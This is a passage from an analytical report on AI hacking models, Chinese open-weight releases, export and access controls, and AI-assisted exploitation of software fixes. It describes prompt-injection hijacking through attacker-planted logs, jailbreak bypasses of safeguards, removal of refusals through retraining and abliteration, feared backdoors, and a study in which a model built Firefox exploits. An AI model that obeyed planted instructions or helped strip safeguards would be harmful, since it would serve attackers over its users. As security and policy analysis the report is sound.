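| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% in English, 26% in Chinese | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 | Not tested | No public attack succeeded |

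A model gets hijacked when it fails to distinguish its user's instructions from text it is only supposed to read. This failure is unrelated to what the model has learned to say about Taiwan. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot all work under Chinese content rules, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models in the same test.

NIST's 2025 announcement presents security weaknesses and censorship together as risks of using DeepSeek. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the results show that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's R1-0528 is a good example of how political censorship in a model is a poor guide to whether it will refuse malicious requests. In the same evaluation, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI later called R1-0528 the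 most censored Chinese model it had tested.

Hijacking is the more immediate danger for security teams. A team investigating a break-in gives the model logs and files that the attacker helped to create. An attacker who expects this could plant instructions in them, such as telling the model to ignore certain entries. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to study its intruder's commands, the model's resistance to such instructions mattered far more than how it answered questions about Chinese history.

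### Removing political censorship

People with the weights can train political censorship out of a model, just as they can remove its refusals to help with hacking. The best-known example is *R1 1776*, a version of R1 that the AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them.

Perplexity's R1 1776 censored none of the 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected, but its answers were not always accurate. The researchers had found a way to make the original R1 answer nearly 98% of the questions without changing its weights. They had two OpenAI models compare 600 pairs of answers from R1 and R1 1776. One judged R1's answer more factual in 58% of pairs, and the other in 62.5%. AI judges can be wrong, and the researchers were testing their own method against Perplexity's model.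 But R1 1776 also falsely described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which shows that a model can still get history wrong after its censorship is removed.

Censorship that has been removed can also come back when a model is compressed. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 refused none of the political topics at full precision, but refused ten groups of those topics after it was compressed to 8 bits per weight to save memory. Perplexity had tested the full version but was running the compressed one for its customers. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Anyone who removes censorship should therefore test the exact version they plan to run.

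Abliteration is cheaper than retraining but leaves more of the slant in place. Ko, who is a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested two models before and after abliteration with pairs of opposing statements. For each pair, the score was

P(yes to Taiwan's position) − P(yes to Beijing's position),

so a model that always sided with Taiwan would average +1, and one that always sided with Beijing −1. An abliterated Qwen model stopped refusing questions about 1989, and its average rose by 0.21 to 0.34 depending on the script. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Four sentences of standing instructions then raised its score to at least +0.93. Ko used heavily compressed models and took Taiwan's constitution as the standard for the correct answers, which Beijing would obviously dispute.

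Another way to avoid the censorship is to distill a Chinese model, which means training a new model on its answers. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that the San Francisco company CTGT had done this with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In tests with 152 pairs of prompts, the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese models, and it studied only one pairing of an original and a new model. The result probably depends on the training examples. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples, the resulting model censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan.

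Removing political censorship doesn't have to remove safety refusals. In Rager and colleagues' tests, the compressed R1 1776 still refused requests about weapons and fraud. But anyone who can retrain a model to discuss Tiananmen can also retrain it to write ransomware. If developers found a way to make safety refusals permanent, a Chinese developer could use it to make political censorship permanent.

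### Inspecting a model for hidden behaviour

Access to the weights also helps outsiders investigate. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights without DeepSeek's filters, so it could be sure that the refusals came from the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a closed model's behaviour comes from its weights or from a filter. Rager and colleagues checked their search program on an open model whose safety training data is public, and it found 31 of the 36 topics the developers had trained the model to refuse. The program looks for refusals, so it can miss a slanted answer. It also can't show whether a developer intended a refusal.

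US officials also fear that Chinese models contain backdoors, hidden behaviour that could, for example, send a user's data to an attacker. Semafor reports that nobody has produced solid evidence of one. That is only modestly reassuring, because a backdoor might respond to a phrase that no tester has tried. CrowdStrike knew which words to test because China's political sensitivities are well known. An arbitrary trigger would be much harder to find, even with access to the weights. Organisations that use these models for sensitive work should therefore still check the code the models write and limit what their agents can reach.

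## Whether limits on access and release keep the capability from attackers

Limits on access have probably kept the best hacking models from most attackers for a few months at a time. They work while a model stays on its developer's servers, though even there outsiders have reached restricted models and got around safeguards. Once the weights are public, governments can make a model less convenient to find or rent, but they can do almost nothing about copies people already have.

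### Project Glasswing as a barrier

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, they use the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they don't need a copy of the weights. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

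If an outsider gets into a partner's account, Anthropic can close it, and the outsider keeps only the answers they already have. A leak of weights is much worse because the developer can't take back the copies. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download.

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes a handful of members of a private online forum who had used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) questioned how effective the limited release could be if a Discord group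 could get in that quickly. The group apparently did no harm, but a spy who got in the same way would have had little reason to disclose it.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, and required each to meet its security standards first. More members means more ways in. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n organisations is then

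1 − 0.99^n,

which is 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200. The 1% is invented, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need advanced hacking capabilities for defence. With that many users, leaks are practically certain, and the barrier depends on how quickly the company notices them.

Nobody can count the attacks that Glasswing prevented, but it did gain some time. About 20 weeks passed between the announcement and the publication of the weights for GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model to come near Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. That fits the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured in July. Limits on a closed model can't keep its capabilities scarce for much longer than that lag, however well the developer enforces them.

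### One model under two sets of rules

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly this happened, given that in April Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release.

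A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for the general release of such a model. It later said it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch. Outside testers, including AISI, also contributed to thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards. The safeguards may have become strong enough in that last week, but the timing is a reason to look at how they have performed since.

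The two-model arrangement continued with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 61.7% on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, while Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers can use Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, so only classifiers and refusals keep them from using a model that is better at this test than one Anthropic reserved for vetted users. Checking the identity of Mythos customers does not stop someone who gets around the classifiers on Opus.

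OpenAI vets defenders too. In late June it made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that the model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. An attacker therefore needs to get past only one of the two companies' checks.

Companies also can't predict from vetting what an approved user will do later, so both companies monitor use as well. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default. Some vetted customers have an agreement that it keeps none of their data, and for now they can keep that agreement when using Mythos 5.2. Anthropic plans to replace this exception with automated monitoring of data held in the customer's own storage. Until then, it will have less evidence if someone inside one of these organisations misuses the model.

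### Bypasses, borrowed accounts and theft

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer today. It expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks. It aims to make narrow jailbreaks useless for serious attacks and universal ones very expensive to find, and to catch whoever uses them.

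Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak: how much it adds to what the user could do with other available tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 scores low on the first because, Anthropic reports, every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself to assess a report about its own product, although CAISI also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

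Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. A persistent attacker might still get through, but a closed service records the blocked attempts and can ban the account. The new classifier also blocks more of honest users' ordinary programming requests.

Attackers can avoid a ban on their own account by using someone else's. In a lawsuit that began in late 2024, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting exposed customer credentials, using them to access AI services, and reselling that access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access to models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Someone who buys an ordinary account still faces the classifiers, so a vetted account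 is far more useful to an attacker, which is why Anthropic's requirement for phishing-resistant logins matters.

Geographic limits have also failed at times. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building an internal platform to covertly distil American models on a large scale. If he is right, Moonshot sent US services a very large number of requests, and the services did not stop it in time.

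The worst failure would be theft of the weights, since a thief would get the model without classifiers or monitoring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, listed 38 ways someone might steal them. They did not think AI companies could yet stop the most capable states from doing so. Access limits therefore protect better against criminals than against intelligence agencies, which can also gain access to these models by recruiting someone at an approved organisation.

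### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government had foreign intelligence agencies in mind when it restricted Anthropic's models. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

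Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon's bypass prompted the letter. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that, by the same standard, hardly any company could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

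The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on one provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software in the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

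An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes concern among developers and their customers about how far the government might take this power. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a congressional letter asking what facts supported the claimed risk and whether the department had followed the statute's interagency process. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

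On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted US organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had its new classifier. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

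The order seems to have kept little, if anything, from foreign spies. They could have used weaker models, which the order didn't cover, to do what Amazon's researchers did. The best argument for the order is that officials didn't know on 12 June whether someone would extend the bypass into a universal jailbreak, and switching the model off prevented that while they investigated. This argument is stronger for suspending Fable 5 for a few days than for suspending Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders had.

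Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the order. CAISI dates the release to 16 June, though SecureWorld gives 13 June. The model could not replace Mythos 5, but anyone could keep a copy, and it came out when American defenders had lost access to their best models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably laughing at Americans "cutting each other off left and right".

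The June order suggests that access to a model in the cloud is easier to regulate than software that people download, at least for a government willing to shut out everybody. Tech Policy Press argues that cloud access may be even harder to regulate. The order took effect within hours because one American company ran all the servers, and no government could have cut off access to GLM-5.2 in this way. The difficult part was telling users apart, and a developer with better identity checks might have kept its American customers connected.

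### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced a two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay, Axios reports. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the release date as 25 August, which would make the delay 11 days, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* gives it as 28 August.

The delay gave partners a chance to find problems while Z.ai could still fix them for everyone. It also kept the weights from anyone who wanted to alter them. But it was too short to give much of a head start on fixing other people's software.

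The delay also applied only to GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists Z.ai's subscriptions and API as ways to use the model while the weights were pending, so customers could apparently use some version of it under Z.ai's supervision. The same article reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Anthropic's researchers later used to build an exploit for about $20. An attacker who could make do with Flash didn't have to wait for the larger model's weights.

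Z.ai's other step was a new licence. GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, a standard text that lets people do almost anything with the software. GLM-5.3's licence is nearly the same, with one added condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if it meets both of these tests:

- it lets others run or fine-tune the model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data;
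- it and its affiliates had more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into their own products, or only pass requests to someone else's copy, are exempt.

The review could make the largest cloud companies add monitoring before they offer GLM-5.3 to millions of customers. But those companies already have large security teams, and the licence doesn't cover the small hosting firms with loose rules that an attacker would prefer. Criminals who run their own copy will ignore the licence, which can be enforced only by finding them and taking them to court. Flash has the plain MIT licence anyway.

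When Z.ai announced the model, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication. It still took more precautions than most developers of open-weight models had before.

### What governments can reach

Governments have proposed or adopted several measures that affect open-weight models. Most can influence future releases, but hardly any can affect models whose weights are already public.

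| Measure | Does it reach foreign developers? | Does it reach copies already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on publishing weights, or tests before publication | Only through US hosting sites and customers | No |
| US sanctions and trade restrictions | Can cut them off from US suppliers | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | No |
| China's draft export controls | Yes, those in China | No |
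| Pressure on hosting sites | Yes, if they use those sites | No, though new copies become harder to find |
| Duties on cloud providers | Yes, when their models run on those clouds | Yes, when someone runs a copy on rented machines |

### The United States

The Trump administration has encouraged American open-weight models and threatened the developers of Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to support open-source and open-weight AI. A year later, after Kimi K3 was announced, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible. American companies need a licence to sell certain goods to the foreign organisations on that list. Uren thought some additions were almost certain. In August Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

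The July threats were about distillation, which officials describe as theft of American technology. If sanctions stopped it, Chinese models might improve more slowly. Uren cites two specialists who doubt that distillation explains much of these models' progress. One of them is Dean Ball of OpenAI, a company that would benefit if distillation did explain much of it.

The Entity List also hasn't stopped Z.ai from publishing models. The Commerce Department added the company in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and it has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but it doesn't prevent the company from posting model weights or Americans from downloading them.

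A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics warned that this could make it a crime to download DeepSeek's models. Such a law would probably stop banks and hospitals from using Chinese models, including for defence. Criminals already risk prison for hacking, so they would have little reason to obey it.

American developers are easier to regulate. The Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models could prevent an American company from publishing one. Export law would be an awkward way to do the same, because US regulations generally exempt software that its owner has made public. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on AI weights, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered closed models but not published ones. The exemption for public software does not cover files that instruct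 a machine to make a gun, yet those files are still easy to find online, which suggests that a similar exception for AI weights would achieve little.

American limits on access or release would have the most effect on a model well ahead of those Chinese developers publish. Limits on a model at the same level would mainly change which country's model people download.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of its documentation requirements. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also classify a model this way for other reasons.

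It isn't obvious which side of the line GLM-5.3 falls on. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for every weight the model uses and every token it reads. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after

10^25 / (6 × 40 × 10^9) ≈ 42 trillion tokens.

Leading developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and later training adds more. A threshold based on computing power is also a poor measure of hacking skill, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model but differ greatly in how well they build exploits.

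Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any risks found, and report serious incidents. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists hacking among the systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model.

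Withdrawing a closed model cuts off access to it. If the weights have been published, withdrawal would only remove the download page, and the European Commission has no way to recall the copies. Z.ai sells subscriptions abroad and might comply to protect that business, but a developer with no customers in Europe would have much less reason to do so.

The Act also does little to control altered copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals with a tiny fraction of that compute. The guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use by certain kinds of customer. GLM-5.3 may therefore lose its exemption because of Z.ai's security review, while the MIT-licensed Flash, which has no review, could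 keep it.

### China

The Chinese government is better placed than any other to stop the publication of Chinese models. After reports in July that it was considering export limits, it published draft controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

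The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not cover GLM-5.3. Other open-source exports would get a simplified licence. A developer with a new model on the list might therefore need permission before posting the weights abroad. That would give Beijing an opportunity, which no American or European regulator has, to stop a release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

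How much this would restrain hacking depends on how officials use the simplified licence. They could approve nearly everything, because open-weight models have won Chinese companies users and goodwill overseas. They could also refuse a model because it is commercially valuable and approve one that is good at building exploits. Uren expects the government to become more cautious, since it is unlikely to be comfortable with companies giving everyone powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

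The draft doesn't cover the use of a Chinese model through a website, app or API, whereas the American order of June treated remote use as an export. Beijing's approach makes more sense for hacking, because a developer can still monitor or cut off someone who uses its website.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, an American company that a government could order to remove one. GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads there by 2 September and Flash had 441,348, noze reports. The *GLM-5.3* model card later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed and three retrained versions made by other people. Many downloads are automated repeats, but if only one in a thousand led to someone keeping a copy, there would still be about 400 copies. Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope also host models, and people can share files directly.

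Taking down an uncensored model may still stop some people, such as a teenager who sees a video about it and gives up when the link is dead. Hosting sites could probably do the most good by removing copies that people advertise for crime, since this leaves the original available to researchers and security teams.

Running a large model takes more equipment than storing it, which gives cloud providers some influence over who can run one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. The proposal wasn't designed to catch someone who rents a server to run a finished model. To detect that, a provider would have to look at what its customers run. Banks and hospitals would resist this because they rent private servers to keep their data private.

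Regulating companies that run ready-made models for customers is more practical. These companies already see the requests, so they could use classifiers, keep records and ban abusive customers, as the developers of closed models do. Such a rule would cover copies of GLM-5.3 that Z.ai no longer controls, and many users who can't run the model themselves. But it would also cause legitimate requests to be blocked again, the problem that led Hugging Face to turn to GLM-5.2. Defenders who run the model on their own hardware would be unaffected.

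Attackers could move to a host in a country without such a rule, or buy hardware. Compression is making the second option cheaper. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per weight, compared with the eight bits CAISI used for GLM-5.2. That fits in the memory of an expensive workstation, although such heavy compression usually makes a model less accurate. Limits on Nvidia's chips would not be enough either, because the model card gives instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

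### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedents are lawsuits over encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government over the licence he needed to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

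This reasoning applies less well to weights, because people can't read them the way programmers read source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could use the same argument to defend a limit on models that build exploits. Opponents could reply that researchers learn from weights by experimenting on them, and that people also use models to produce and receive ordinary speech.

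Mandatory tests before release raise the same problem as a ban, because the developer would need approval before publishing. Courts might accept a narrow test with a deadline and a right of appeal more readily than one that leaves approval to officials' discretion. The June order had neither a published standard nor a deadline, though it restricted a commercial service rather than a publication.

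A ban on downloading Chinese models would also affect Americans' right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing for foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. The president also cannot use the law behind most US sanctions to restrict "informational materials", and a court would have to decide whether model weights count. Courts can still uphold restrictions on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court did in 2025 with the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned.

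The government could more easily defend a limit based on how well a model builds exploits than one based on what the model says about Taiwan. Requiring hosting companies to screen requests for attacks would probably be easier still to defend, because it regulates a service they sell and leaves everyone free to publish the model's weights.

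## Whether finding flaws faster helps defenders or attackers more

A head start of a few months for defenders doesn't protect a computer until someone installs a fix on it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check the reports, write fixes and install them on millions of machines.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose a free library for reading image files sets aside memory according to the picture size stated in the file, but never checks that the data fits. A file with too much data overwrites whatever is next in memory, and a skilled attacker can use that to take control of the program. A browser, a messaging app and a hospital scanner all contain the library. In April a security team uses a closed model to find the flaw.

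| Stage | What defenders do | What an attacker with an equally good model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The team confirms the flaw and privately tells the library's maintainer | Find the same flaw in the public source code |
| Repair | The maintainer writes and tests a correction | Find the same flaw in the public source code |
| Publication | The correction enters the public source code | Read the correction and work out the flaw |
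| Release | The maintainer issues a new version, and the makers of the browser, app and scanner build it into their products | Attack any product that still contains the old version |
| Installation | Owners update their machines | Attack the machines that nobody has updated |

Finders usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available, as Help Net Security explains, which gives users some protection. Secrecy works less well if attackers have a model that finds the same flaws, and there are signs that searches overlap. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software listed 7,349 findings in November, of which 1,654 were duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely it is that someone else finds and fixes the flaw first. Overlap helps defenders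 who repair quickly, because each fix removes a flaw that attackers might well have found, but it hurts those who leave such flaws open.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it reported 2,436 findings in 269 software projects, and 53 of those findings were public. Keeping the rest private was normal practice, but about two weeks later anyone could download the model and use it to search the same projects, long before a 90-day period of secrecy would have ended.

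### How a fix reveals the flaw

In the image library, the correction might be one line that rejects any file with more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. Anyone who reads that line can tell what kind of file triggers the flaw. Maintainers often add a test to keep the mistake from returning, and the test may include such a file.

Open-source projects can't easily hide their security fixes. Mozilla puts Firefox's fixes in its public code before they reach users and describes them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships to protect people who update slowly, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). These precautions worked better when only an expert could identify a security fix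 and turn it into an attack.

Keeping source code secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can compare the compiled program before and after an update. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (an N-day is a flaw that is already public), Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent patches for Firefox, whose source is public, and from 8 of 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source is private. Each Windows exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports an estimated cost of roughly $2,000 per exploit.

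### Epoch AI's attack on Firefox

Few attackers could use Mythos Preview, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried the same thing with GLM-5.3. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. They gave the model a released version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and let it work for up to 48 hours. The model had to recognise which changes fixed security flaws, decide which flaws to use and combine them into an attack.

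GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including early experiments and building a realistic offline test environment.

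The published fixes alone did not enable the model to break the most recent versions. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to files, so the model needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. For the newest versions, the study is therefore partly evidence about finding zero-days. This is still a concern, because a criminal running the same model would probably have found the flaw too.

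The researchers spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. They warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

### What the attacker would still have to do

After building the web page, an attacker still has to get Firefox users to open it before they update, perhaps by sending them a link or breaking into a site they already visit. The attacker then has to find something valuable in the stolen files and use it before anyone notices. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites the Firefox exploit as an example of how many steps have to succeed before anyone is harmed. A few weeks earlier, he had written that the world would have been more or less fine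 if Mythos had leaked in April. He largely stands by that, but now doubts that "fine" is the right word, because he expects the software industry to have to make expensive changes.

However, criminals already know how to send links and sell stolen passwords. Anthropic argues that building exploits used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise. If so, automating that one step could make a disproportionate difference.

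Some exploits also take a lot of work to adapt to each target. *php2shell*, by the security company Hacktron, describes a test with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large majority of websites. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a wiki site. Mythos 5.1 took about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol about six. GLM-5.3 got the exploit working on a local copy but failed against the remote target after more than 20 hours. Two other open-weight models never completed the first step. The test covered only one site, but its results are consistent with the open-weight models' weaker performance in long attacks on simulated networks.

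### Shipping fixes faster

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose releases come every R days, fixes enter the public code at random times between them, and an attacker needs a days to build an exploit. The average time the attacker can use each exploit before the fix ships is

(R − a)² / 2R.

An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has, on average, about 12 days to use it before the fix is released if releases come every four weeks, and just under two days if they come weekly. The real figures are higher, because browser makers need several days to test a fix and users don't install it immediately.

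Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has also gone back to keeping its tests for fixed flaws secret until the patch ships, and that it plans to stagger its fixes. To take over Firefox, an attacker normally needs one flaw to run code while the browser displays a page and another to escape its sandbox. If Mozilla publishes fixes for the two kinds of flaw at different times, each patch will reveal only half of the attack. This would not have stopped GLM-5.3 from finding the unpublished flaw in Epoch AI's tests. Mozilla has not said when the new system will start.

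Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to work out how to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. An open-weight model may be too weak to discover a deep flaw but good enough to exploit it once a fix points to it. In that case, defenders with a better closed model have less of a head start than the capability lag suggests, because their own fixes help attackers who have a weaker model.

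### How many flaws people have fixed

By May 2026, Anthropic and its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. The latter figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some partners and does not show how many of the flaws they fixed.

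Outsiders can check only the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. On 2 November its ledger marked 217 as fixed, by VulnCheck's count. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The share fixed was therefore

217 / (217 + 4,866) = 217 / 5,083 ≈ 4%.

This probably understates how many flaws have been fixed. Anthropic's separate dashboard counts every flaw whose maintainer has published a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found 629 such flaws among 5,087 reported, or about 12%. The dashboard showed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, in June, according to the Atlantic Council. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the share fixed doubled while reports tripled.

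Many of the reports are also new. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 reported flaws and 202 fixed ones in early September, so more than half of the reports in November's total were added in the following two months. Some reports will never lead to a fix because they were wrong. The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

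But the ledger gained only 15 fixes in those two months, while Anthropic's total findings rose by almost 12,000 to 37,966. Most of the findings have not reached a maintainer, because Anthropic doesn't have enough people to check them. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities and has an interest in the comparison, calls the result a "staggering failure". Even by the more generous figure of 12%, most of the reported flaws remain open.

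Most flaws are never used in a known attack. The French technology site Clubic, citing VulnCheck, reports that by mid-November 2026 more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, and that attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, or about 1,400. If the share was the same in 2025, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled.

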